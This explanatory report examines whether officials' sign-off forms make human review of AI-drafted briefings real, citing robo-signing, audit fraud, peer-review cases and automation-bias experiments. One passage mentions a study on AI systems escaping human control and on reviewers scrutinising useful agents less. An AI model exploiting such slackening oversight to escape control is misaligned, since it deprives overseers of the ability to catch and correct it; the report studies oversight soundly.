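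They talked to scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Many first insisted that they had never submitted a false report, but after about twenty minutes they usually started to mention "fudging" or "checking the box". One captain described how a nine-man squad would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times, so everybody had a certificate. Officers routinely signed for counselling sessions that had never happened and invented weekday dates for them.

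Some people glanced at an 1,800-word policy on computer use, then ticked a box to say they had read it. Reading it would have taken under eight minutes. Each requirement was possible on its own, and whoever added it could reasonably think it took hardly any time. The designer of a twelve-item form could reasonably think the same if they pictured someone using it for just one briefing.

Units could rarely report that they had not done something. A major said the Army would rather have an invented date than an admission that the session had not happened. The minister's form has the same fault, because a briefing can't go into the folder until every box is ticked.

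Staff officers at the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that nobody believed the compliance data, and one had submitted such data himself in an earlier job. Tolbert and Zucker doubt that a procedure can keep its symbolic power once everyone knows it is empty, but the Army's reports seem to have kept at least their practical use, since Congress and the Defense Department still got their answers on time.

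Wong and Gerras describe ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. The first false signature may bother an officer, but after enough of them, signing becomes a way to get through the bureaucracy. They also think distance makes lying easier, so an officer who would hate to mislead a superior in person might do it by ticking a box on a checklist. Both repetition and distance are present when an official signs forty forms a week on a screen.

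Wong and Gerras did not count the false Army reports, so their interviews don't show what share were false. But the training figures don't depend on anyone's candour. Unless some tasks overlapped, commanders had to leave out or cut short about 14 per cent of the required training. The equivalent figure for the official working alone in the minister's office is 88 per cent.

### Affidavits signed by the stack

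In 23 American states and territories, a mortgage company that wanted to repossess a home had to go to court. Judges usually decided on the papers alone. An employee would swear in an affidavit that they personally knew the facts of the debt, and a notary was supposed to watch them sign. After the housing crash, the number of these cases rose sharply. Companies coped by having employees sign affidavits without checking them, a practice known as "robo-signing".

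Jeffrey Stephan, who signed documents for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified in June 2010 that he received about 400 a day (Maine District Court, *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan*, 2010). In an eight-hour day with no breaks, that leaves about 72 seconds for each. He said he compared the main figures with the company's computer system and looked at the borrower's name. He did not read every paragraph, check that the exhibits were attached or appear before the notary, and he kept no log of what he signed. He believed he was following company procedure.

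Stephan described a partial review, and some signers did less. The inspector general of the US housing department (HUD), which insures many mortgages, investigated the five largest companies in its programme. Most signers at Wells Fargo checked only that their own name was typed correctly, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012). One notary at Bank of America had a target of 75 to 80 documents an hour, or less than 50 seconds each, and his managers judged him on whether he met it.

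An average over a long period can hide signing that was too fast for real review. Bank of America's ten busiest signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000 documents in two years, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). Over 500 working days, even 78,000 documents allows about three minutes each, which sounds plausible for a short affidavit. But one former employee described signing stacks 12 to 18 inches high without review, and others admitted signing large volumes unread during unrelated meetings. A manager quoted in Credit Slips' *HUD Inspector General fills in some details on robo-signing and other abuses* (2012) estimated that she signed 100 documents in half an hour or less, which is at most 18 seconds each. Volume also varied widely, from 4,000 documents a month to more than 64,000 across the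 bank. The time calculation should therefore use the hours people actually spent signing, and cover the busiest week as well as the average one.

The bank had quality control, but the staff responsible testified that they concentrated on whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible. An office does much the same when it has a second official check forms for missing ticks.

It is hard to say how many of the affidavits were wrong. Investigators asked JPMorgan Chase to support the debts stated in 36 of them. It could do so for only four, and three of those were inaccurate. The other 32 may have been right, but nobody could tell because Chase's software had overwritten the account histories. In October 2010, Bank of America announced that it had reviewed its process, found no problems, and would resubmit 102,000 affidavits.

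In 2012, the five companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement that banned them from paying employees by volume in ways that encouraged undue haste.

An office that starts drafting with AI can get a similar jump in volume without hiring more reviewers. The time calculation is therefore worth repeating whenever output rises, even if the form hasn't changed.

### Reading the records

If officials had enough time to review the drafts, or nobody can say whether they did, the next step is to check the records behind the forms. A monthly summary is no use for this. The records to request are the drafts' version history, the times when officials opened and approved them, the comments, and any messages sent back to the policy team.

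Suppose the log shows that one official approved four briefings at 17:41, 17:42, 17:42 and 17:44. It looks as if she didn't read them, but she may have read all four on paper that afternoon and recorded her approvals at the end. Her calendar could show which happened. If she was in meetings until 17:30, she didn't have time to read all four, which total 19,200 words.

Kasneci and Kasneci suggest mean review time as one sign of whether oversight is real, but a mean is easy to misread. An official who spends ten seconds on each of 38 briefings and an hour on each of two others averages just over three minutes. Comparing each review time with the draft's length works better, because longer texts take longer to read. An official who spends eleven seconds on both a short note about a ribbon-cutting and a long paper on rail franchising has not read the rail paper.

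Repeated wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because "No issues found" may be true on both forms. A detail that belongs to another document, such as a comment approving "the bus figures" in a ferry briefing, is stronger evidence. An Army captain told Wong and Gerras how this kind of copying began in his unit, which had to make a slide presentation about every incident. After a couple of months, he was saving old presentations and pasting from them whenever something similar happened.

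The order of events also matters, because a signature that predates the final version of a briefing certifies an earlier draft. Early deadlines can cause this. A colonel described a unit whose situation report was due on Friday, so battalions had to report on Thursday and companies on Wednesday, before some of the events they were describing had happened. An office that wants forms by four for a folder that closes at six will also get premature signatures, even from honest officials. Backdating is harder to excuse. A panel of the U.S. Congress (2010) reported that some people who signed mortgage documents testified to backdating. An office can detect it by comparing the date typed on a form with the time the computer saved it.

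Numbers can also be suspiciously convenient, as when pollution auditors' readings cluster just below the legal limit.

### BF Borgers

The American audit firm BF Borgers showed several of these signs at once. Companies that sell shares to the American public must have an outside firm audit their accounts. The partner in charge must review the work, and a second person, the engagement quality reviewer, must approve it before the firm issues its report. The auditors record all this in workpapers.

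The market regulator, the SEC (2024), found that Benjamin Borgers, the firm's owner, had told staff to copy the workpapers from each client's previous audit and change only the dates. The copies recorded planning meetings that had never happened, and approvals by Borgers and a quality reviewer that neither had given. Between January 2021 and June 2023, 369 clients used the firm's work in their filings, and in at least 75 per cent of those filings the work did not meet the required standards.

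The firm's software let each person sign off a workpaper electronically. According to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers*, Borgers gave one employee several usernames, and that employee signed as the staff auditor, the partner and the quality reviewer within seconds. Anyone counting signatures would have found three on each workpaper, although one person had made them all.

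The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Both accepted a permanent ban from practising before the SEC as accountants.

The firm's workload was already a warning sign before that. The audit regulator's report, the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022), lists 168 clients and four partners leading audits. One partner was responsible for 147 audits, according to a passage quoted by Hamilton & Associates Law Group. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would have less than 14 hours for each audit.

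The inspectors examined parts of ten audits and found serious deficiencies in all ten. They pick audits that look risky, so this doesn't mean that all the firm's audits were deficient. In one of the ten, the firm carried out and reviewed a significant number of procedures only after it released the audit report. The SEC brought its charges more than a year after the inspection report.

Few offices will match the scale of the fraud at BF Borgers, but the case shows that a complete set of signatures proves little when one person can produce all of them. An office that relies on electronic approvals would benefit from finding out who can sign in as whom, and from checking a few approvals against something the signer doesn't control, for example by asking the policy team whether anybody rang them about the bus figures.

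### When nobody ever sends a draft back

When reviewers never reject a draft, how much their silence reveals depends on how many faults there were to find.

Let p be the share of drafts that contain a fault, and d the share of those faults that a reviewer catches when she really reviews. For simplicity, assume one fault per faulty draft. The chance that she flags any given draft is then p × d, and the chance that she doesn't is 1 − pd. If the drafts are independent of each other, the chance that she flags none of n drafts is

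(1 − pd)^n

Suppose one draft in ten is faulty and she catches half of the faults, so the chance that she flags any given draft, pd, is 0.05. The chance of no flags in 60 drafts, a week and a half's work for the office, is then 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent, so a real reviewer would rarely flag nothing. Now suppose the office switches to a better AI system and only one draft in a hundred is faulty. If she still catches half of the faults, the chance of no flags in 60 drafts rises to about 74 per cent, and it would take 598 drafts to reduce it to 5 per cent.

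| Share of drafts with a fault | Chance of no flags in 60 drafts, if the reviewer catches half | Drafts needed to bring that chance down to 5% | Time at forty drafts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 59 | 1.5 weeks |
| 2% | 55% | 299 | 7.5 weeks |
| 1% | 74% | 598 | 15 weeks |
| 0.1% | 97% | 5,990 | almost 3 years |

So better AI makes a record with no reported problems harder to interpret. In the last row, the supplier would probably have replaced the AI system several times before the lack of reported problems became informative.

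The 5 per cent is the chance that a reviewer who really reads the drafts would record no problems, not the chance that this reviewer is doing her job. Estimating the second chance requires comparing her with an official who never reads and so is certain to record no problems. If you start out thinking that real review and empty review are equally likely, and one draft in ten is faulty, 60 drafts with no recorded problems should cut your confidence in real review from 50 per cent to about 4. If one in a hundred is faulty, your confidence should fall only to about 43 per cent.

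The same method applies to the office's 1,040 completed forms, with no briefing sent back. If one draft in fifty was faulty and officials caught half of the faulty ones, the chance of sending none back would be about one in 35,000, and it would be reasonable to conclude that hardly anybody was reviewing. If one draft in a thousand was faulty, the chance would be 59 per cent, and the forms would be almost no evidence of whether officials were reviewing.

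The formula contains p and d only as a product, so an office where a tenth of drafts are faulty and reviewers catch a tenth of the faults will have the same record, on average, as one where a hundredth are faulty and reviewers catch them all. Yet the first office lets nine faulty drafts in every hundred through to the minister, while the second lets through none. Telling the two offices apart requires an independent estimate of p, which could come from a back-check, in which somebody else repeats a sample of the reviews.

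The drafts may not be independent, either. If the AI system misreads one evaluation and six briefings cite it, an official who misses the error once will probably miss it six times. Such clusters make it more likely than the formula suggests that an official will flag nothing, so the figures in the table are minimums.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of faults as the AI improves. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 14 expert interviews, reports that people review the output of AI agents less critically as the agents prove useful. The study was about AI systems escaping human control, and it did not measure the effect. But if the effect holds for briefings, and reviewers go from catching half of the faults to a fifth, the office in the third row of the table would need about 1,500 drafts instead of 598.

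Questions offer a partial way round this, because people who read carefully also ask about things that turn out to be fine. An official might ring a statistician about a surprising figure and learn that it is correct. If a careful reader questions one sound draft in twenty, the chance of no questions in 60 drafts is about 5 per cent, even if the AI system never makes a mistake. It is therefore worth looking for questions as well as rejections. Many offices don't record these questions because they changed nothing. Officials could start inventing questions once they knew somebody was counting, though the policy team would soon notice pointless ones.

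### When AI fills in the form

Until recently, a specific comment was good evidence that somebody had read the draft. An official had to open the evaluation to write "the 14 per cent in paragraph 3 should be 4, see the evaluation's summary". An AI system with access to the briefing and its sources can now write a dozen comments like that in under a minute.

This has already happened on a large scale in academic peer review, where experts fill in a form about each paper submitted to a conference. In November 2025 the computer scientist Graham Neubig became suspicious of reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. The reviews were "very verbose with lots of bullet points", according to Glasswings' *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), and called for analyses that reviewers in the field don't normally request. He offered a reward to anyone who could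 scan all the reviews for AI-generated text.

Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, took up the offer. It classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews, or 21 per cent, as entirely AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram has a commercial interest in such results, but it ran its detector on reviews from 2022, before AI writing tools were in common use, and reports that the detector labelled none of them fully AI-generated.

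The figure doesn't measure how many reviewers skipped the paper. Some may have read it closely and had an AI system write up their notes. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. But a conference organiser can no longer infer from a long, specific review that the reviewer has read the paper.

An invented example shows how much this matters. In it, half of all officials review their briefings. Of those who do, 90 per cent write detailed comments, while only 10 per cent of those who don't make some up. A form with detailed comments therefore has a 90 per cent chance of coming from an official who did the review. If everybody then gets an AI assistant, and 80 per cent of the non-reviewers submit detailed comments too, that chance falls to 53 per cent, even though more forms now have detailed comments.

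Explanations after the fact have the same weakness. In the IBSpot.com case, some of the clerk's explanations of her citations seem to have been AI-generated too. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people who approve AI output in high-stakes work justify the decision in their own words. This is a good idea if the words are theirs, but a text box can't ensure that. An AI detector would also flag officials who did the review and used AI only to tidy their sentences.

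An AI check of the draft may well be useful. If the system compares the bus briefing with the evaluation and finds that 14 should be 4, the minister gets the right number even though no official spotted the error. The office should then record this as an automated check and name the system that ran it. An official who pastes the result into her own form and ticks "I have read the whole briefing" without having read it is still signing a false statement. The checking system may also miss the same things as the system that wrote the draft. If both search a database that lacks the second cycling study, neither will find it.

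Evidence that a person reviewed the draft should be harder to generate than comments. Changes to the draft are useful if the official can explain why she made them. A log of the sources she opened also helps, although clicking through ten links takes less than a minute. A short conversation is probably harder to fake than either. The day after she signs, someone could ask her what the evaluation found and which part of the briefing she trusted least. An official who spent an hour on the briefing will usually have an answer, and asking takes five minutes.

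## Check whether filling in a form makes reviewers catch more AI errors

Even without a form, an official would catch some wrong figures. Her records may show that she read the bus briefing, but they can't establish whether the twelve items made her more likely to notice the 4. To find out, researchers would have to give two similar groups the same AI drafts, give only one group the form, and count the errors each group caught. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with officials and a sign-off form. Two recent experiments come fairly close, though their results seem at first to conflict.

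### When only objections need paperwork

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 Americans a small amount to check figures on Prolific, a website for online tasks. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly read from it, and the participant marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

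Participants who clicked "correct" could move straight on to the next table. A randomly chosen half could also do so after clicking "incorrect", but the other half first had to enter the right figure.

Participants who had to enter corrections rejected fewer of the wrong figures, but also fewer of the right ones. Beck and colleagues call this tendency to avoid the extra work weak, and it did not reduce overall accuracy. These participants judged 68 per cent of the figures correctly, compared with 66 per cent in the other group, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that allowed for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent.

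The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) correctly cites the experiment as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correcting takes extra effort. The requirement didn't make people worse at the task as a whole, though a reader of the report could easily conclude that it did.

An office should worry about the result anyway, because overall accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If an official wrongly objects to a figure, the policy team spends a few minutes confirming it, but if she accepts a wrong one, the minister may repeat it in parliament. Accuracy is also a poor measure when errors are rare. If one briefing in fifty is wrong, an official who approves them all unread is right 98 per cent of the time.

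Beck and colleagues expected people to avoid the extra work because survey researchers had found that respondents tend to avoid an answer when they notice it leads to further questions. Many approval forms have the same structure, requiring a comment only when the reviewer does not approve. The minister's form does too, in effect, because an official can approve a briefing with twelve ticks but has to tell the policy team what is wrong if she sends it back.

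The researchers also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 fee, for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but it had no consistent effect. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, but Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best. Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors that looked like mistyped digits and about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong cell, but only 31 per cent of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. A bonus can't give people that understanding, nor would it have made Wednesday's official aware of the second cycling study.

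### When both choices need a reason

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested a different kind of paperwork on students in a data science course at an American university. Each student had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. An AI system then suggested eight changes to it, and the student decided which to accept.

The researchers had instructed the system to make four of the eight suggestions bad in specific ways. One cited an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references. Another proposed irrelevant data, a third drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and the fourth recommended a structure that did not suit a proposal. All the students saw a note saying that AI content can include mistakes.

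Of the 129 students in the main comparison, 65 only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Students who gave no reasons accepted 65 per cent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 41 per cent among those who gave reasons. Students who gave reasons still accepted most of the sound suggestions. Their rate was 86 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

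A fall of 24 percentage points is large for such a simple change, but students still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. Many of their reasons were thin. They accepted bad advice with remarks such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and some wrote "Not really necessary" beside every flawed suggestion. About one in six of those who had to give reasons accepted all eight suggestions anyway, and they took less than half as long as the others to decide.

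Some students also rejected bad advice for the wrong reason. Among those who turned down the invented theory, 24 said it contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it, and only 14 mentioned that it might be false. A student who rejects a fake theory because it doesn't fit their argument may well accept one that supports it. An official could likewise accept an invented study that supports the minister's policy.

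Writing reasons takes time as well. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, those who gave reasons took a median of 297 seconds over the eight suggestions, and those who only clicked took 121. The difference is about 22 seconds per suggestion. At that rate, giving a reason for each of twelve items on forty briefings would add nearly three hours a week, which is more than half of the five hours that an official covering the week alone has for reviewing.

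Reasons can also come too late to help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes how accountants should work with AI, warns that compulsory checking can become a formality or make people more attached to an early mistake. It offers no data on this, but Tetlock and his colleagues saw something similar in people who had already taken a position.

### When inspectors tick every item

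Most sign-off forms require reviewers to tick boxes, which is much quicker than writing reasons. The best evidence on whether ticking boxes helps comes from restaurant inspections in and around Seattle.

Until 2005, inspectors there wrote the violations they noticed in a blank space on their score sheet. A revised sheet then required them to mark every critical item "IN" or "OUT" of compliance, but they still recorded less critical violations from memory. Ho, Sherman and Wyman (2018) realised in *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* that this change was close to an experiment. If a list of boxes reminds people to look, inspectors should have started citing the critical items more often relative to the others.

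The revision also changed many of the rules, so Ho and colleagues identified 15 that had stayed the same and confirmed their choices with staff who had managed the change. They followed 37 inspectors through 95,087 inspections between 2001 and 2009. The inspectors had received no training on the checklist or the 15 rules, so training could not explain any improvement.

Citation rates did not rise after the change. Inspectors cited the average critical item in 1.2 per cent of inspections before it and 1.1 per cent after it, while the rate for less critical items fell from 4.4 to 4.2 per cent. The statistical analysis comparing the same inspectors in the same restaurants also found no detectable effect of the checklist. The checklist did not make inspectors more consistent with each other either.

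The inspectors had plenty of room to improve. They cited hand-washing violations in 3 per cent of inspections, whereas federal inspectors had observed them in 76 per cent of their own restaurant visits.

One old rule, which required restaurant staff to have food safety training, did get more attention. The revision moved it from near the end of the sheet to second place and reclassified it as critical, and citations for it rose from 7.5 to 11 per cent of inspections. This is only one item, and several things about it changed at once, but it suggests that an item's position and apparent importance matter more than whether it has a box beside it. Ho and colleagues add that there is little good evidence that such training changes how staff behave, so the new sheet may have drawn inspectors' attention to the wrong thing.

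This result is less surprising than the fame of checklists in surgery and aviation may suggest. Ho and colleagues found 79 earlier studies of what checklists achieve, 68 of them about healthcare, but no published measurement of the effect in aviation. Randomised trials in medicine reported 21 main results, of which 11 were positive, nine inconclusive and one negative. Hospitals had also often introduced the checklist together with training, teamwork and data on their own failures, any of which might have caused the improvements, whereas the restaurant inspectors were given only the checklist.

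The inspectors were experienced and probably set in their habits, so a checklist might help beginners more. They were also inspecting kitchens, which is very different from reviewing a fluent AI draft.

### Does unequal paperwork explain the results?

The two AI experiments may have had different results because people prefer whichever choice involves less work. Beck and colleagues added work only to objections, and people objected less. Tao and colleagues added it to both choices, so accepting a suggestion no longer saved work. If this is right, a form that requires comments only from reviewers who object will make errors more likely to get through.

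The table sets out what people had to do in each case.

| Who checked | To approve | To object | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, Beck and colleagues | Click | Click | Comparison group |
| Online workers, Beck and colleagues | Click | Click and enter the right figure | Accepted more wrong figures |
| Students, Tao and colleagues | One click for all eight | Choose suggestions individually | 32% accepted everything |
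| Students, Tao and colleagues | Click for each | Click for each | 31% accepted everything |
| Students, Tao and colleagues | Click and reason for each | Click and reason for each | 16% accepted everything |
| Inspectors before 2005, Ho and colleagues | Nothing | Write the violation down | Comparison period |
| Inspectors after 2005, Ho and colleagues | Mark "IN" | Mark "OUT" | No detectable change |

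The explanation fits the online workers but not the students. Students who only clicked had the same amount to do whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, and so did students who wrote reasons, yet one group accepted far fewer flawed suggestions than the other.

A third group of 62 students provides a more direct test. They could accept all eight suggestions with one click, as in many commercial writing tools, while being selective took more effort. In this group, 32 per cent accepted everything, compared with 31 per cent of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately. The difference should have been much larger if ease were the main reason for accepting everything. Similarly, making the restaurant inspectors mark the items that passed did not lead them to find more that failed.

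People may take more care over a choice when they have to support it. The online workers, who had to support only their objections, made fewer mistaken ones, while the students, who had to support their acceptances as well, accepted fewer bad suggestions. This explanation fits both AI experiments better than the possibility that clicks take too little effort to matter and entering a figure takes enough to put people off. If it is right, the comment box for reviewers who object protects the policy team from unnecessary queries, but the form would also need a box for reviewers who approve, to protect the minister from errors they might otherwise miss.

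The two experiments also differ in ways that have nothing to do with forms:

- The students were judging changes to their own writing, whereas the online workers were checking figures about companies they had no connection with.
- Finding the right figure is part of the task itself, and somebody may be sure that a figure is wrong without knowing the right one. Writing a reason demands less.
- The students who wrote reasons spent longer on their decisions, and thinking for longer may have been enough to help them.
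- A request for reasons may have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the students did not become warier of the sound ones.

A better experiment would give everyone the same AI drafts and randomly assign each person a form that requires no reasons, reasons only for objections, reasons only for approvals, or reasons for both. A fifth group, which Tao and colleagues suggest, would write something equally long that did not involve judging the draft.

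If reviewers mainly avoid work, those who must give a reason only when they approve should object most often, even to sound passages, and those who must give a reason either way should do no better than those who never have to. If reviewers take more care over decisions they have to justify, both groups that give reasons for approving should catch more errors without raising many more false alarms. If extra time helps, the fifth group should improve too. Until somebody runs this experiment, it is reasonable to suspect that asking for comments only on objections discourages some objections, but there is stronger evidence that requiring a reason for approval helps.

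### Telling reviewers that they are responsible

Signing also reminds the reviewer that she will have to answer for the draft. Psychologists began testing whether such reminders reduce the errors people make with automated systems long before anyone used AI to write briefings.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students watched gauges and a map in a simulated flying task. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to act, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the instruments never were. The aid failed to mention six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out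 of 100, compared with 84 for students without it. An AI system could similarly improve the minister's briefings on average while making officials worse at noticing its errors.

In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result for 52 students who used an automated aid to identify targets in simulated combat. Students made more errors when the aid was right 60 per cent of the time than when it was right 80 per cent, but accountability removed this difference.

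The results for professionals were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested trained pilots in airline-style cockpits and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Professional pilots may already feel accountable, so an experimenter's instructions would add little. The same could be true of a senior official who has signed documents for twenty years.

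People choosing job applicants with the help of an AI system did not respond to a reminder of their responsibility either. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) told some participants that they were responsible for the decision and others that the system could make errors. Only those told about errors checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly than people given just general information. Participants who checked more thoroughly also tended to choose more suitable applicants. So a line at the top of the form such as "This system often omits unfavourable studies" may be more useful than "You are responsible for the accuracy of this briefing".

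Newer work on AI advice suggests that raising the stakes helps only partly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 876 people in which advice from an AI system appeared automatically, as an AI draft does. The advice lowered the share of questions people answered correctly by about 20 percentage points when nothing was at stake, and by about 13 when something was. People who saw the advice were also less willing to say they did not know, and the stakes made no detectable difference to that. This suggests that an official who cares about the result may still trust a draft too much, although the experiment did not involve a signature and did not repeat the flight studies.

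Mixed results are what Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for useful accountability would lead one to expect.

### Signing at the top of the form

For several years, moving the signature from the bottom of a form to the top looked like an easy way to make people more honest. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (2012) reported that people who signed a declaration before filling in a form cheated less than people who signed afterwards. The idea was that signing first would make people think about honesty before they had the chance to lie.

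The paper contained two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, in which people could earn more money by exaggerating how well they had done on a task. In the third study, 13,488 car insurance customers reported their mileage. Those who signed at the top of the form reported about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of honesty. Governments tried to use the idea in their forms, and other researchers cited the paper hundreds of times.

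Some of the original team later tried to build on the finding with new colleagues but could not reproduce it. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments with 5,794 people in total, and signing first made no difference in any of them. One of the six closely repeated the first laboratory experiment, with 1,235 participants instead of 101.

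They also looked again at the insurance data. The two groups' odometer readings differed by more than 15,000 miles on average before the study began, though they should have been similar because the company had supposedly divided its customers at random. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, according to Many Co-Authors' *Living #100*, a page with a note from one of the paper's authors.

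Signing may still be useful. Kristal and colleagues tested where the signature goes, and say they do not have enough evidence to judge whether signing is better than not signing at all. In other laboratory experiments, people cheated less after making an honesty pledge than without one. Participants in these experiments were tempted to lie about their own performance, so the results apply more to an official who ticks item 1 without reading than to one who reads the briefing and misses the 4. An office can put the signature wherever is convenient, since it has no good reason to expect that moving it to the top will make officials tick more honestly.

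### From students to officials

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and paid online workers, who spent minutes or hours on a task and whose careers were not at stake. None of the experiments tested senior officials signing off on briefings that somebody else would act on, so real reviewers could do better or worse than these participants.

There is some reason to expect expert reviewers to be better at catching errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. Nine found the bias and four did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their normal work, as they did in all four experiments that found none. An official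 who has worked on transport for ten years may not need to write down a reason before doubting that a small pilot scheme raised passenger numbers by 14 per cent.

However, the experiments were probably too short to show how routine affects reviewers. Half of the suggestions the students received were flawed, as were four of the seven figures on which Beck and colleagues scored their participants, so anyone who paid attention soon had reason to be careful. An official may read thirty sound briefings in a row and come to trust the system before it produces a bad one. The students also never had to explain a delay to an annoyed colleague.

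An office could test whether its own form helps, but in a small office the test would take years. Suppose officials now catch half of the faulty drafts and a new form would raise this to 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, the office would need about 385 faulty drafts under each form. If one draft in ten is faulty, it would need about 7,700 drafts in all. At forty briefings a week, the test would take nearly four years, and by then the office would probably be using a different AI system.

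## Compare with sign-off rules already applied to AI drafts

Courts have been trying out sign-off rules on AI drafts since 2023, on far more documents than any single office produces. In court, unlike in most offices, an opponent gains by finding a false citation, so errors the signer misses have a fair chance of being caught.

Judges have worded their rules very differently, though not as a planned experiment. Some require lawyers to say whether they used AI, while others require them only to confirm that the citations are correct.

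### What a signer swears to

In April 2025 Daniel An lost a motion in Delaware's Court of Chancery because it cited false legal authority. The judge, Lori Will, who later heard *Leiske v. Kidd*, presumed the false authority had come from an AI system. Her *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* (2025) required An to attach a sworn statement to any later filing in the case that he prepared with generative AI. The table lists what he had to swear.

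| What the signer swears | What somebody else could check | What it adds to an ordinary signature |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped to prepare the filing | Little, without access to the signer's accounts | New information |
| Which AI tool it was | Little | New information |
| Which pages, paragraphs or sections it created | Little | New information |
| A human reviewed that text for accuracy and completeness | Nothing, from the filing alone | Mostly repeats the existing duty |
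| Each citation is accurate and supports the point made | Everything, by looking up the citations | Repeats the existing duty in plainer words |

An ordinary signature in that court already certifies a reasonable inquiry into the law, so the order mainly adds information about the AI. Knowing which paragraphs came from an AI system could help a judge's clerk decide where to look first, but it would not help the minister's office, where an AI system drafts every briefing.

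The statement about human review is the weakest of the five because the signer doesn't have to say who reviewed the text, when, or how. Will asked Richard Rollo for all of that in 2026, but only after his brief had gone wrong. "Completeness", like item 11 on the minister's form, is also hard to swear to, because a signer can confirm that a case exists but can hardly know that the motion leaves nothing out.

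An opponent can check the citations without any certificate. The oath adds a penalty for lying about them and makes it harder to plead ignorance. But the order covered only filings that An prepared with AI. If he used AI and left out the certificate, he would break the order, but the court would have no sure way to know he had used AI.

Eight months later Christian Douglas Wright (2025), a magistrate in the same court, issued an order with the same title in *Dorsey v. Jones*, after two briefs had cited false authority. It repeats Will's wording almost exactly, but with two slips. It misnames the publisher Thomson Reuters as "Thomas Reuters", and it requires the signer to confirm that each authority stands for the cited "provision". Will wrote "proposition", which is the correct word for what a case stands for, since a provision is part of a statute or contract. The second slip probably misled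 nobody, but signers are required to check for errors of this kind.

A New York rule quoted by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) includes a better question. Anyone who signs a filing prepared with AI must state whether they personally reviewed it for accuracy and, if so, describe in detail how they verified it. An opponent can test a detailed description. If a lawyer writes that she opened every case in a legal database, for example, the database may have a record of it. The rule seems to let signers answer no, but few attorneys will, because the same rule makes it a violation for them to sign without reviewing.

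### From one judge's order to statewide rules

In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person would check any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Lawyers in New York had just been caught citing invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, for which a judge imposed a $5,000 penalty that June. Other judges soon issued their own orders. In Arizona, James Soto's order of September 2023 required disclosure as well as certification.

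The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, proposed a similar rule for all its filings. The proposal, quoted by the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, would have required lawyers to certify that they had not used generative AI or, if they had, to vouch for the text it generated. InternetUA reports that lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough, and the court dropped the plan in 2024. In February 2026 the court fined a lawyer $2,500 over invented citations, so it evidently did not need the certificate to punish such errors.

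Some courts only remind litigants to check AI output. Skadden's *SDNY Amends Local Bankruptcy Rules To Streamline Chapter 11 Processes* (2024) describes a new rule in New York's federal bankruptcy court, whose amended rules took effect on 30 September 2024. The rule tells litigants to "review and verify any computer-generated content" but does not ask for disclosure or a certificate, according to Greenberg Traurig. In the Northern District of Texas, where Starr sits, a brief must disclose any use of generative AI on its first page, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026), and a judge can order the lawyer to identify the parts where it was used.

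States began setting rules for AI use in court filings in 2026. Since 1 June, New York's state courts have let lawyers use AI without disclosing it, but lawyers must independently verify that a filing contains nothing fabricated, LexBlog (2026) reports. Connecticut's judges also require independent verification and threaten to end the cases of people who ignore the rule, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

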